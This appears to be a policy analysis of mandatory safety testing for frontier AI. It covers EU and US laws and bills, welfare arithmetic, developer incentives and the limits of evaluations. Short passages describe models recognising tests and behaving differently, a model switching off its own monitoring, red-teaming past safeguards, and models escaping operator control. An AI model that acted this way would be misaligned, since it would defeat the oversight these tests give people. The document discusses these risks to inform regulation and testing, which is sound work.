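# Does mandatory safety evaluation of frontier AI make the public better off?

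## What a testing mandate is, and which ones exist

An AI testing mandate legally requires a company that builds an AI model to test it for dangerous abilities, commission someone else to test it, or hand it over for testing. The European Union has a mandate in force, three American states have passed laws that come close to one, and members of Congress have introduced several bills. All of these concern a small class of very capable models and a few harms, chiefly help with a biological or chemical weapon, attacks on computer networks, and a model escaping its operators' control. Supporters expect a mandate to catch dangers that a company in a hurry would miss. Critics doubt that the tests show much and object to the cost and delay. "Testing" covers at least six policies, any of which a government can adopt without the others, though both sides often speak of it as a single policy.

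### Models, tests and testers

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the developer trained it on broad data and that people can use it for many tasks. Nobody knows a model's capabilities until somebody has tested it, so legislators decide which models a law covers by using proxies that a company can find in its own records. The most common is training compute, the number of elementary arithmetic operations that computers perform while training the model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶, so only the EU's rules cover a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The American laws add a second proxy, the developer's revenue, which exempts small firms from the heavier duties.

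A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, that could contribute to serious harm. To test capabilities, testers might build a test network and count how many of its computers the model breaks into, or ask the model questions that someone growing a pathogen would need answered and have biologists grade the replies. To test tendencies, they might give the model a chance to switch off its own monitoring and see whether it does. In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, they try to get past the model's safeguards by persuading or tricking it. The testers then compare the result with a threshold, ideally one set beforehand.

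American legislators define serious harm in much the same way. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes falls in share prices and information that anyone could find elsewhere. An evaluation of whether a chatbot gives biased hiring advice may be worth having, but these laws don't cover it.

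Three parties take part. The developer trains the model. The regulator is a public authority with power to enforce the rules. A third-party evaluator is any other tester, typically a non-profit or a specialist firm. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, but it counts as a third-party evaluator because it has no enforcement power.

### Six rules under one name

A testing mandate requires the developer to run safety evaluations, usually before release. Much depends on who chooses the tests. A legislature can prescribe them, point to an outside standard, or let the developer write its own plan and hold the developer to it.

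A disclosure requirement obliges the developer to publish its test results or report them to an authority, but not to ask permission for anything. It does not by itself require any testing, so a company that had run no tests could comply by disclosing that.

An audit requirement brings in an outside reviewer, but "audit" can mean two things. In a compliance audit, the reviewer checks the company's actions against the law or the company's own published plan. In an adequacy assessment, the reviewer judges whether the safeguards are good enough. A company that faithfully carries out a poor plan passes a compliance audit but fails an adequacy assessment. Either can be done without running new tests on the model.

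Under a right of access, the state decides what to ask, and the developer must let it examine the model itself or see the documents behind the developer's claims.

An approval requirement forbids release until an authority has cleared the model. People often confuse it with a suspension power, which lets an authority suspend a model it finds dangerous. If the authority does nothing, the model can be released under a suspension power but not under an approval requirement. For an authority with few staff and much to check, that difference may matter more than the wording of the safety standard.

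Public funding pays for tests, or for the institutes that run them, and obliges nobody.

Strictly speaking, a testing mandate is a duty to carry out, commission or submit to a safety evaluation. This includes duties to test, rights of access that the state uses to test, and approval requirements that depend on a test result. Audit duties count only where the auditor examines the model and not just the paperwork. Disclosure and public funding do not count, though most laws combine them with the other measures.

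### The existing rules

| Rule | Date | Threshold | What it requires | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duty since 2 August 2025; Commission powers since 2 August 2026 | 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports; access for the Commission | Developer must reduce the risk; Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall, and can fine |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | A public safety framework, which the developer must follow; summaries of risk assessments | Whatever the framework provides; fines for departing from it |
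| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California | Close to California's | Fines for breaches of the duties; no suspension power |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Compute threshold; heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | Framework, disclosure, annual compliance audit | Redacted audit report goes public; fines for breaches |
| US executive order | 2 June 2026 | The National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark | Nothing binding; developers may give up to 30 days' access | No legal consequence |
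| UK testing | Since 2023 | None; by agreement | Nothing binding | The institute tells the developer; it cannot delay release |

Of these, only the European rule directly requires developers to test their models. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model above the compute threshold is one. The developer must evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, conduct and document adversarial testing, and reduce any risks identified. The article does not prescribe specific tests.

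The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, set in advance how much risk it will accept, and evaluate its models for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also agrees to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting the model on the market, and to bring in independent external evaluators. It doesn't need external evaluators if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must still show by other means that it meets Article 55.

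For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU thus imposes a duty to test and a duty to report to the authority, and gives the Commission a right of access and something close to a suspension power. It has no approval requirement, so a developer that has filed its report may release the model without waiting for an answer.

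The American states started with disclosure instead. Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents this approach as a response to a dilemma: regulating too early may entrench methods that do not work, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. A large developer must publish a framework that sets out how it assesses its models for catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and summarise the assessments when it releases a model.

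This amounts to a duty to test on the developer's own terms. A company that commits to limited tests in its framework breaks no rule by running just those, and a company that gets an alarming result only has to take the steps set out in its framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company departs from its framework, fails to file a required report or makes a false statement, but releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a violation.

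Ziosi and colleagues note that New York and Illinois adopted the design. New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reporting a safety incident from California's 15 days to 72 hours and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois went further by requiring an outside audit. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, every large developer must hire an independent auditor once a year from 1 January 2028. According to a law-firm summary in the National Law Review, the auditor needs expertise in frontier-model safety and may have no financial conflict of interest. The auditor's report must cover the developer's internal controls and its "substantial compliance" with the Act. So this is a compliance audit, and the legislature left each developer to judge whether the framework it writes is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer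 must publish a redacted version and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

From 2027, the Illinois law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's identity, its Illinois premises, certain ownership information and its contacts for regulators. This requirement resembles a licence, but no official uses the statement to decide whether a model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with half a billion dollars of revenue.

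The US federal government has only the outline of a right of access to frontier models. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before they release it to other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier plan. The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models the order covers, based on a benchmark of cyber capabilities whose contents are secret. The order expressly says it should not be read as creating a licensing or preclearance requirement, as a law-firm summary on Mondaq notes. The same lawyers expect participation to be "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", since a company that declines risks harm to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds.

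There is some reason to believe them. In the same month Washington forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. None of the testing rules in the table gave the government that power. The executive can therefore do more to a developer than the statutes alone suggest, and a developer can predict little about when it will act. In September the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. It is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

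In Britain, the publicly funded AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models before and after release if their developers agree. It shares its findings with the developer and publishes some of them. No law requires developers to take part or to wait for the results before releasing a model.

### The proposals in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties of each:

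- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risk assessments by the time of release, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual compliance audit.
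- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over the same period, must in addition retain an "independent verification organization", a third-party evaluator that holds a licence from the Commerce Department.

The federal bill counts expenditure as well as revenue, so it would reach some companies that avoid the states' heavier duties. A young laboratory that has spent $3 billion over three years and earned $200 million avoids those duties in all three states but would fall in the bill's middle tier.

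Unlike the Illinois auditor, the licensed verifier would judge whether risk mitigation is adequate. Under the House bill, mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The verifier would therefore come close to judging whether release leaves the public better off, which no rule now in force requires anyone to do. This would be hard for a testing organisation, because a safety evaluation gives evidence about what a model can do, less about how likely anyone is to misuse it, and none about its benefits.

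If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can continue only with a new finding. The developer can demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary carries the burden of proof, and can then go to federal court. The fine for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day. But "imminent" means present or impending, and many bad test results will not meet that definition. A model that could help a skilled chemist but has not yet been misused may fail the adequacy standard without meeting the condition for an order. The bill's remedies for such a model are the corrective action that verifiers must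 be ready to prescribe and fines for developers who breach their duties.

Another weakness in the drafting is that the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. If better training methods made a dangerous model possible with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover that model.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to the company's spokesperson in the CNA report, the draft would require developers to test their frontier models, be open about the findings and have independent evaluators examine them. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, rather than earn a licence from it as under the FRONTIER Act, and they too would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The draft also differs from that act in what follows a bad result.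 *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the department could not suspend a model on its own authority. It would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, that it exceeded the familiar thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and that it came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. No other agency could suspend a model.

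Neither of these proposals contains an approval requirement. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes much closer. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access before release for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days. They would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill therefore sits between an approval requirement and a right of access. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further and require the Energy Department to approve models before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

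On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the newest proposal, its *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Covering use matters because a developer can run a model internally for months before selling it, and a rule that applies only at release misses that period. The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use, through its emergency orders.

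A law can also let a government stop a model without requiring anyone to test it. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would exclude incidents that occur during structured testing. The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

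By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and records no action in the weeks that followed. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse.

Trahan is already rewriting her bill for the next Congress, in which her party will hold both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties of their own on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, a clause aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The main change, in the outline Trahan released on 19 November, is that the bill would override only weaker state laws and leave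 stricter ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not published the full text by the end of that month.

### Supporters and opponents

Some of the companies a mandate would bind have asked for one. OpenAI endorsed a binding duty in a June 2026 policy paper, and Anthropic did so with its draft bill. AP reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute wants AI systems tested before use. Gottheimer wants the government to do the testing because, he argues, outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances.

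The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, oppose a binding duty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, focuses on replacing state laws with a single national standard. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and any federal bill would need his signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, to become law.

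Some opponents of federal bills do not want less regulation. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, strongly opposed the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, before the FRONTIER Act. Its director, Sacha Haworth, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

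## When a test is worth having: welfare and the value of information

A strict testing rule may leave people worse off even if every developer obeys it. A rule makes the public better off if regulatory welfare is higher with the rule than without it. Regulatory welfare is the expected benefit to the public, minus the expected harm and the costs of testing, delay and administration. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 counts as a loss of 5. The public includes the model's users, bystanders, and the developer's own staff and shareholders, so money a company spends on a test is a cost even if no taxpayer pays it.

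### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and a regulator must decide whether to allow its release. The model is dangerous with probability 0.1. Releasing a safe model yields 10, releasing a dangerous one yields −50, and holding back either yields 0. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody knows the real ones.

Without a test, the regulator has to treat every model alike. Releasing a model yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, compared with 0 for blocking it, so the regulator allows release. With perfect knowledge, it would release only the safe models, for an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 5 per model, so a test that costs more than 5 can't be worth having, however accurate.

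Real tests make mistakes. A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, a test would sort 100 models like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

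Releasing the 17 flagged models would yield 9 × 10 − 8 × 50 = −310, so the regulator holds them back. Releasing the other 83 yields 81 × 10 − 2 × 50 = 710, or 7.1 for each of the 100 models. The test therefore raises welfare per model from 4 to 7.1. The gain of 3.1 is 4 in avoided harm minus 0.9 in benefits that the public loses because the test flags nine safe models. If testing, delay and administration together reduce welfare by 1 per model, welfare is 6.1, which is still 2.1 higher than with no test.

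More than half of the flagged models are safe, which is normal when testing for something rare. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a medical example. One person in a hundred has a condition, and a test catches 95% of those who have it but also wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. Someone who tests positive has only about a 16% chance of having the condition. The regulator is still right to hold back flagged models, because a flag raises the chance of danger from 10% to 47%, and with these stakes release makes sense only if that chance is below one in six.

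### When the result changes nothing

The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves when a decision can depend on a test result. In the example, it is 3.1. This value depends on the decision as much as on the test's accuracy.

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model reduces welfare by only 5 rather than 50. Releasing the 17 flagged models would then yield 9 × 10 − 8 × 5 = 50, compared with 0 from holding them back, so the regulator should release them too. It would release every model whatever the result, as it would have without a test. The test would be as accurate as before, but it would have no value, and the public would be worse off by whatever the test cost.

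The same thing happens when the harm is very large. If a dangerous release caused harm of 500, the regulator should hold back even the models that pass, because 2 of those 83 would still be dangerous, and their harm would outweigh the benefit of the other 81.

| Cost of releasing a dangerous model | Best decision without a test | Welfare without a test | Welfare with the test, before its cost | Value of the test |
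|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Release | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 50 | Release | 4 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| 90 | Either | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 200 | Hold back | 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 500 | Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test is most valuable when the regulator would otherwise be close to indifferent between releasing a model and withholding it. It has no value if the harm is below 11.25 or above 405, and if it costs 1, it is worth having only when the harm is between 23.75 and 355. Someone who thinks frontier models do little damage may therefore call this test useless, because they would release every model anyway. Someone who thinks one bad release could be ruinous may agree, because they would release nothing without a test that missed far fewer dangerous models.

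### What welfare is not

How well things turn out for the regulator is easier to measure than welfare, but it is a poor substitute. An official who will be blamed in the newspapers for a disaster, but not thanked for a useful model, does best by holding back every model. In the example, this policy cuts welfare from 4 to 0.

The number of tests is no better a measure. If a dangerous release costs only 5, a regulator could truthfully report testing all 100 models, even though the money spent on those tests had achieved nothing.

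The number of dangerous models a test finds can be a misleading measure of how much it benefits the public. A test that flags every model finds all ten dangerous ones, but then no model reaches the public. The number found can also fall while welfare rises. If developers who expected a test built safer models, so that only 5 in 100 were dangerous, the test would find 4 instead of 8, but welfare before costs would rise from 7.1 to 8.05.

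### Blackwell's theorem

Apart from its cost, the test in the example could not have made things worse, because the regulator was free to ignore it. David Blackwell proved a more general result in 1951 and extended it in 1953. His theorem compares a test with a noisy version of it, whose results someone could produce by randomly altering some of the original results, without examining the model again.

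As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the theorem, three conditions are equivalent:

- The second test is a noisy version of the first.
- Any strategy that a decision-maker could carry out with the second test is also possible with the first.
- Every decision-maker who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule does at least as well with the first test, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever is at stake.

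Suppose a clerk loses one in four flags before they reach the regulator. The test's sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.6, its false alarm rate falls from 0.1 to 0.075, and its value drops from 3.1 to about 2.3. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) notes in its account of the theorem that adding noise can never raise the expected outcome. Having no test is equivalent to the clerk throwing away every result, so free information cannot hurt a single decision-maker who uses it well and whose situation does not change in response.

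The theorem doesn't rank every pair of tests. For example, it can't rank the original test against a more sensitive one that catches 95% of dangerous models but flags 30% of safe ones, because neither is a noisy version of the other. If the harm from a dangerous release is 50, the original test is better, with a value of 3.1 against 2.05. If the harm is 200, the more sensitive test is better, with a value of 5.3 against 4.1. A legislature that prescribes a particular test is therefore also making a judgment about how bad the harm would be.

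Each of the theorem's conditions is in doubt for AI, so supporters of a mandate can't assume, as they sometimes do, that more information must be better. Tests cost money and take time. The regulator and the developer both make decisions based on the result, which the developer has often produced. Officials can also use a result badly. For example, if the harm were only 5 and a regulator held back flagged models out of habit, welfare would fall from 8.5 to 8. And the developer can change its model or its safety work once it knows that a test is coming.

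### The case for a mandate in seven premises

To show that a mandate leaves the public better off, its supporters need all of the following:

1. Developers test too little unprompted. If they would run the same tests anyway and act on them in the same way, a mandate adds only paperwork.
2. Tests are informative. A test has to flag dangerous models more often than safe ones, even though some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.
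3. Results reach the regulator undistorted. A developer that designs, runs and reports its own test has chances to shade the result at each stage.
4. Developers' responses do not undo the gain. If the test made them complacent and the share of dangerous models rose from 10% to 20%, welfare after costs would be 4.2, barely more than the 4 the public would have had with no test and no complacency.
5. The regulator decides better with the result than without it. It needs the power to act, and it has to hold back the right models.
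6. The gain exceeds the cost. In the example it does, by 3.1 to 1.
7. No cheaper instrument does as well. Governments could also make developers liable for harm, tax risky releases, insist on gradual release, or pay for tests without requiring them.

Most of these premises are matters of degree. A mandate can still make the public better off if one premise is somewhat weak, but weaknesses add up, and a few would be enough to eliminate the example's margin of 2.1.

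### Why a developer might test too little

The first premise concerns additional testing, meaning testing that would not happen without a mandate. Suppose that complying costs 1 for every model, because even a developer that already tests has to repeat or document the work for an authority. If all the testing is additional, the public gains 3.1 for that cost of 1. If half of it is additional, the gain falls to 1.55. If less than about a third is additional, the mandate costs more than the public gains.

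A company doesn't bear all the harm its product does, which gives economists a standard reason to expect that it will test too little if left alone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, illustrates this with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Such a fault endangers not only the people in the cars but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. Likewise, a hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack may never have been a customer of the model's developer. Even customers put only weak pressure on a developer, because they can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and so can't pay more for a safer one.

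Limited liability widens the gap, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and its shareholders can't lose more than they invested. These limits rarely matter for a faulty toaster, but they mean that most of the loss from a pandemic falls on other people even if a court finds against the developer on every point.

In the running example, suppose the developer collects the full 10 from releasing a safe model but expects to bear only 10 of the 50 in harm that a dangerous one causes. Releasing the 17 flagged models would then yield it 9 × 10 − 8 × 10 = 10, so it would release them. Like the regulator facing a small harm, it has no reason to buy the test, because no result would change its decision. It would hold back a flagged model only if it expected to bear more than 11.25 of the harm, and would pay 1 for the test only if it expected to bear more than 23.75, almost half, even though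 the test is worth 3.1 to the public. A developer that collected only part of the benefit would have less to lose by holding back, so these thresholds would be lower.

Test results can also benefit rivals. If a developer pays for months of testing and publishes its finding that a safeguard fails, competitors can fix their own safeguards without paying for the tests. If it keeps the finding secret, its competitors' users stay exposed.

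*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related case, in which part of the benefit of a developer's safety investment goes to its customers. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run a chatbot. The supplier decides how much to invest in safety before it bargains with each firm over the fee. Because the firms keep part of the gain from a safer model, the supplier may invest less than would be best for the market as a whole. Competition among the firms, however, generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model covers everyday errors, such as bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. It supports the premise only by analogy, and it also shows that competition need not reduce safety at every point in the supply chain.

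Competition among the developers themselves is more worrying, because testing takes time. If the first company to release a new kind of model wins customers, data and talent that later ones can't get, each week of testing puts those gains at risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also warns that competitive pressure may discourage companies from taking part in safety frameworks. But Askell and colleagues concede that being first isn't always an advantage. A follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that followers often do better. If that holds for AI, developers have less reason to skimp on testing.

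### Why developers test at all

Some developers test their systems, which they would never do if they bore none of the harm. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model a purely self-interested developer that can first release an AI system to a small group of users as a trial, then decide whether to release it to everyone. A larger group makes the trial more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. Even without regulation, the developer will sometimes give up short-term profit to run such a trial, because the information helps it decide.

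The developer holds back from full release only when it doubts from the start that full release is in its own interest. Otherwise, it releases to everyone at once. Full release will usually look worthwhile to the developer, because in this model it bears only one person's share of the harm to society but collects revenue from every user.

Guerreiro and colleagues add that developers may also under-test because they are more optimistic than everybody else. This could happen even if a company paid for all the harm it caused. Suppose the developer in the running example would bear the full 50 but put the chance of danger at 2% instead of 10%. Out of 100 models, it would expect the test to flag about 10 safe ones and fewer than 2 dangerous ones. It would release the flagged models anyway, so it would see no point in the test.

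Companies have other reasons to be careful, since unsafe products damage their reputations and invite lawsuits and regulation. Askell and colleagues treat a company that seeks only profit as a worst case, because many of the people who run these companies care about what their products do. Theory therefore supports the premise in general, but it can't determine how much testing a given developer does.

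### What developers do unprompted

The cleanest evidence predates the EU's duty to test, which took effect in August 2025. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published an edition of its AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies on their safety practices. It covered seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (Hardin, 2025). Only the first three reported any testing for high-risk capabilities such as help with bioterrorism or cyberterrorism (relayed in the Croatian technology magazine Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*). Even their tests often lacked a clear rationale or rigorous standards.

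More companies have since written safety frameworks for managing risk. Twelve published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But these are only plans, and in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) still found a growing divide between the top three companies and the rest, partly because few of the others had adopted robust evaluations.

The Future of Life Institute's latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026. For risk assessment, the reviewers gave a C+ to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a D+ to Meta and a D− to xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) failed.

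The three leading companies document their evaluations and test versions of their models without the training to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide dangerous abilities. They also bring in outside testers and pay people who find flaws. Sometimes they act on what they find at a cost to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, then its most powerful model, only to a handful of trusted organisations because it was so good at exposing security weaknesses, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report published by NDTV.

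Testing by the nine companies in the index still has large gaps. None of them ran a human uplift trial on the flagship models that the index covers. Such a trial compares how well people carry out a harmful task with and without the model's help, and it provides about the most direct evidence one could want on misuse. Almost none of the companies obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI, the only one to disclose how the timing of external tests relates to internal use of a model, indicated that outside testers finished only "after some period of broad internal use". That is late if the danger is a model escaping its developer's control.

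The leading developers have also retreated from promises about how they would respond to a bad test result. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do, as one would expect from the argument about racing.

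These grades need some discounting. The institute campaigns for mandatory testing, although the seven reviewers who set the grades are outside experts. Companies decide what to disclose, so an F may reflect secrecy as much as neglect. The institute also can't verify what they disclose. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey. NDTV reports that Mistral, which lets anyone download and modify its models, told AFP the framework doesn't suit how it develops AI.

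A different problem affects only the 2026 grades, which probably overstate what the companies would do if no law applied to them. By then the European and Californian rules applied, and several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Meta, which had reported no dangerous-capability testing in July 2025, had carried out more internal and external evaluations by June 2026. The law may have caused that, or Meta may have been catching up anyway.

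Outsiders find it hard to judge even the best developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many frontier developers invest substantially in safety, but point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. They also say that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

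The first premise therefore looks true for most developers and only partly true for the leading three. A mandate would make companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral run tests that, on the public evidence, they mostly don't run now, if the law applies to them and somebody can enforce it. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, many of the required tests would repeat existing work, and a mandate would mainly add tests they neglect, such as uplift trials and tests before internal use. Because those three build many of the most capable models, a smaller share of the required testing would be new than a count of companies would suggest. The American state laws lower that share further by placing their heavier duties on developers with high revenue, who include the companies already testing most.

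However, counting existing tests can make a mandate look more redundant than it is, because a developer may run a test without acting on the result. In the running example, if the developer tests and then releases the flagged models anyway, the public gets the same 4 as with no test, minus the cost of testing. California's law leaves more room for this than the EU's Article 55 because it lets developers test on their own terms.

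## How much current tests reveal

More testing helps only if testers can use the results to tell dangerous models from safe ones, so the case for a mandate also depends on current tests being informative. For some dangers, they clearly are. If a model breaks into a well-protected practice network, testers know it can do so. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with more time or better tools. Tests of how a model tends to behave are even harder to interpret.

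### How accurate a test has to be

In the running example, one model in ten is dangerous, releasing a safe model adds 10 to public welfare, releasing a dangerous one subtracts 50, and the test wrongly flags 10% of safe models. If the regulator holds back every flagged model, average welfare per model is 3.1 + 5 × sensitivity, where sensitivity is the share of dangerous models the test catches. A test that caught none would yield 3.1, less than the 4 from releasing everything untested, because the regulator would still hold back some safe models. If testing, delay and administration reduce welfare by 1 per model, the mandate makes the public better off only when sensitivity is above 0.38.

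| Sensitivity | Welfare after costs if the regulator obeys every flag | Welfare after costs if it ignores flags too weak to act on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 0.18 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.38 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.8 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

A poor test does less harm when the regulator correctly judges how much its results show. If the test's sensitivity (the share of dangerous models it flags) is below 0.18, a flagged model has less than a one-in-six chance of being dangerous. The regulator should still release it, and the public loses only the cost of the test.

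The test's value also depends on how often it raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 30% of safe models instead of 10%, it would need a sensitivity above 0.74 to be worth its cost.

With the original false alarm rate, a test that missed half of all dangerous models would still justify the mandate. Critics are right that tests can't prove a model safe, but this doesn't show that a mandate is a waste, because a test can justify one while falling far short of proof.

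### From a score to a claim about harm

A test score describes how one model did on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. To support a claim about harm, testers also need a threat model, an account of who or what might cause the harm and how, and a proxy task that resembles the harmful one but is safe to run. They must draw out the model's full ability, decide what score is too high, and give some reason to think the result carries over to real use. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) listed the assumptions behind this kind of reasoning and argued that many could not yet be well justified.

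A threat model fails if it leaves out a possible attack. If testers think of three ways to attack a water company and the AI finds a fourth, a clean result on the first three is little evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart think testers working with specialists may be able to list the attacks a human criminal would find, though a hostile state's would be harder to anticipate. They see no good way to list the attacks open to an AI system acting on its own, because it may notice some that people don't.

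A low score on a proxy task is reassuring only if the harmful task requires the skills the proxy tests. If a model fails an exam on laboratory technique, but someone could fail the same exam and still grow the pathogen by another method, the failing score doesn't rule out the danger. A high score is a false alarm if the model would be no use in a real attack.

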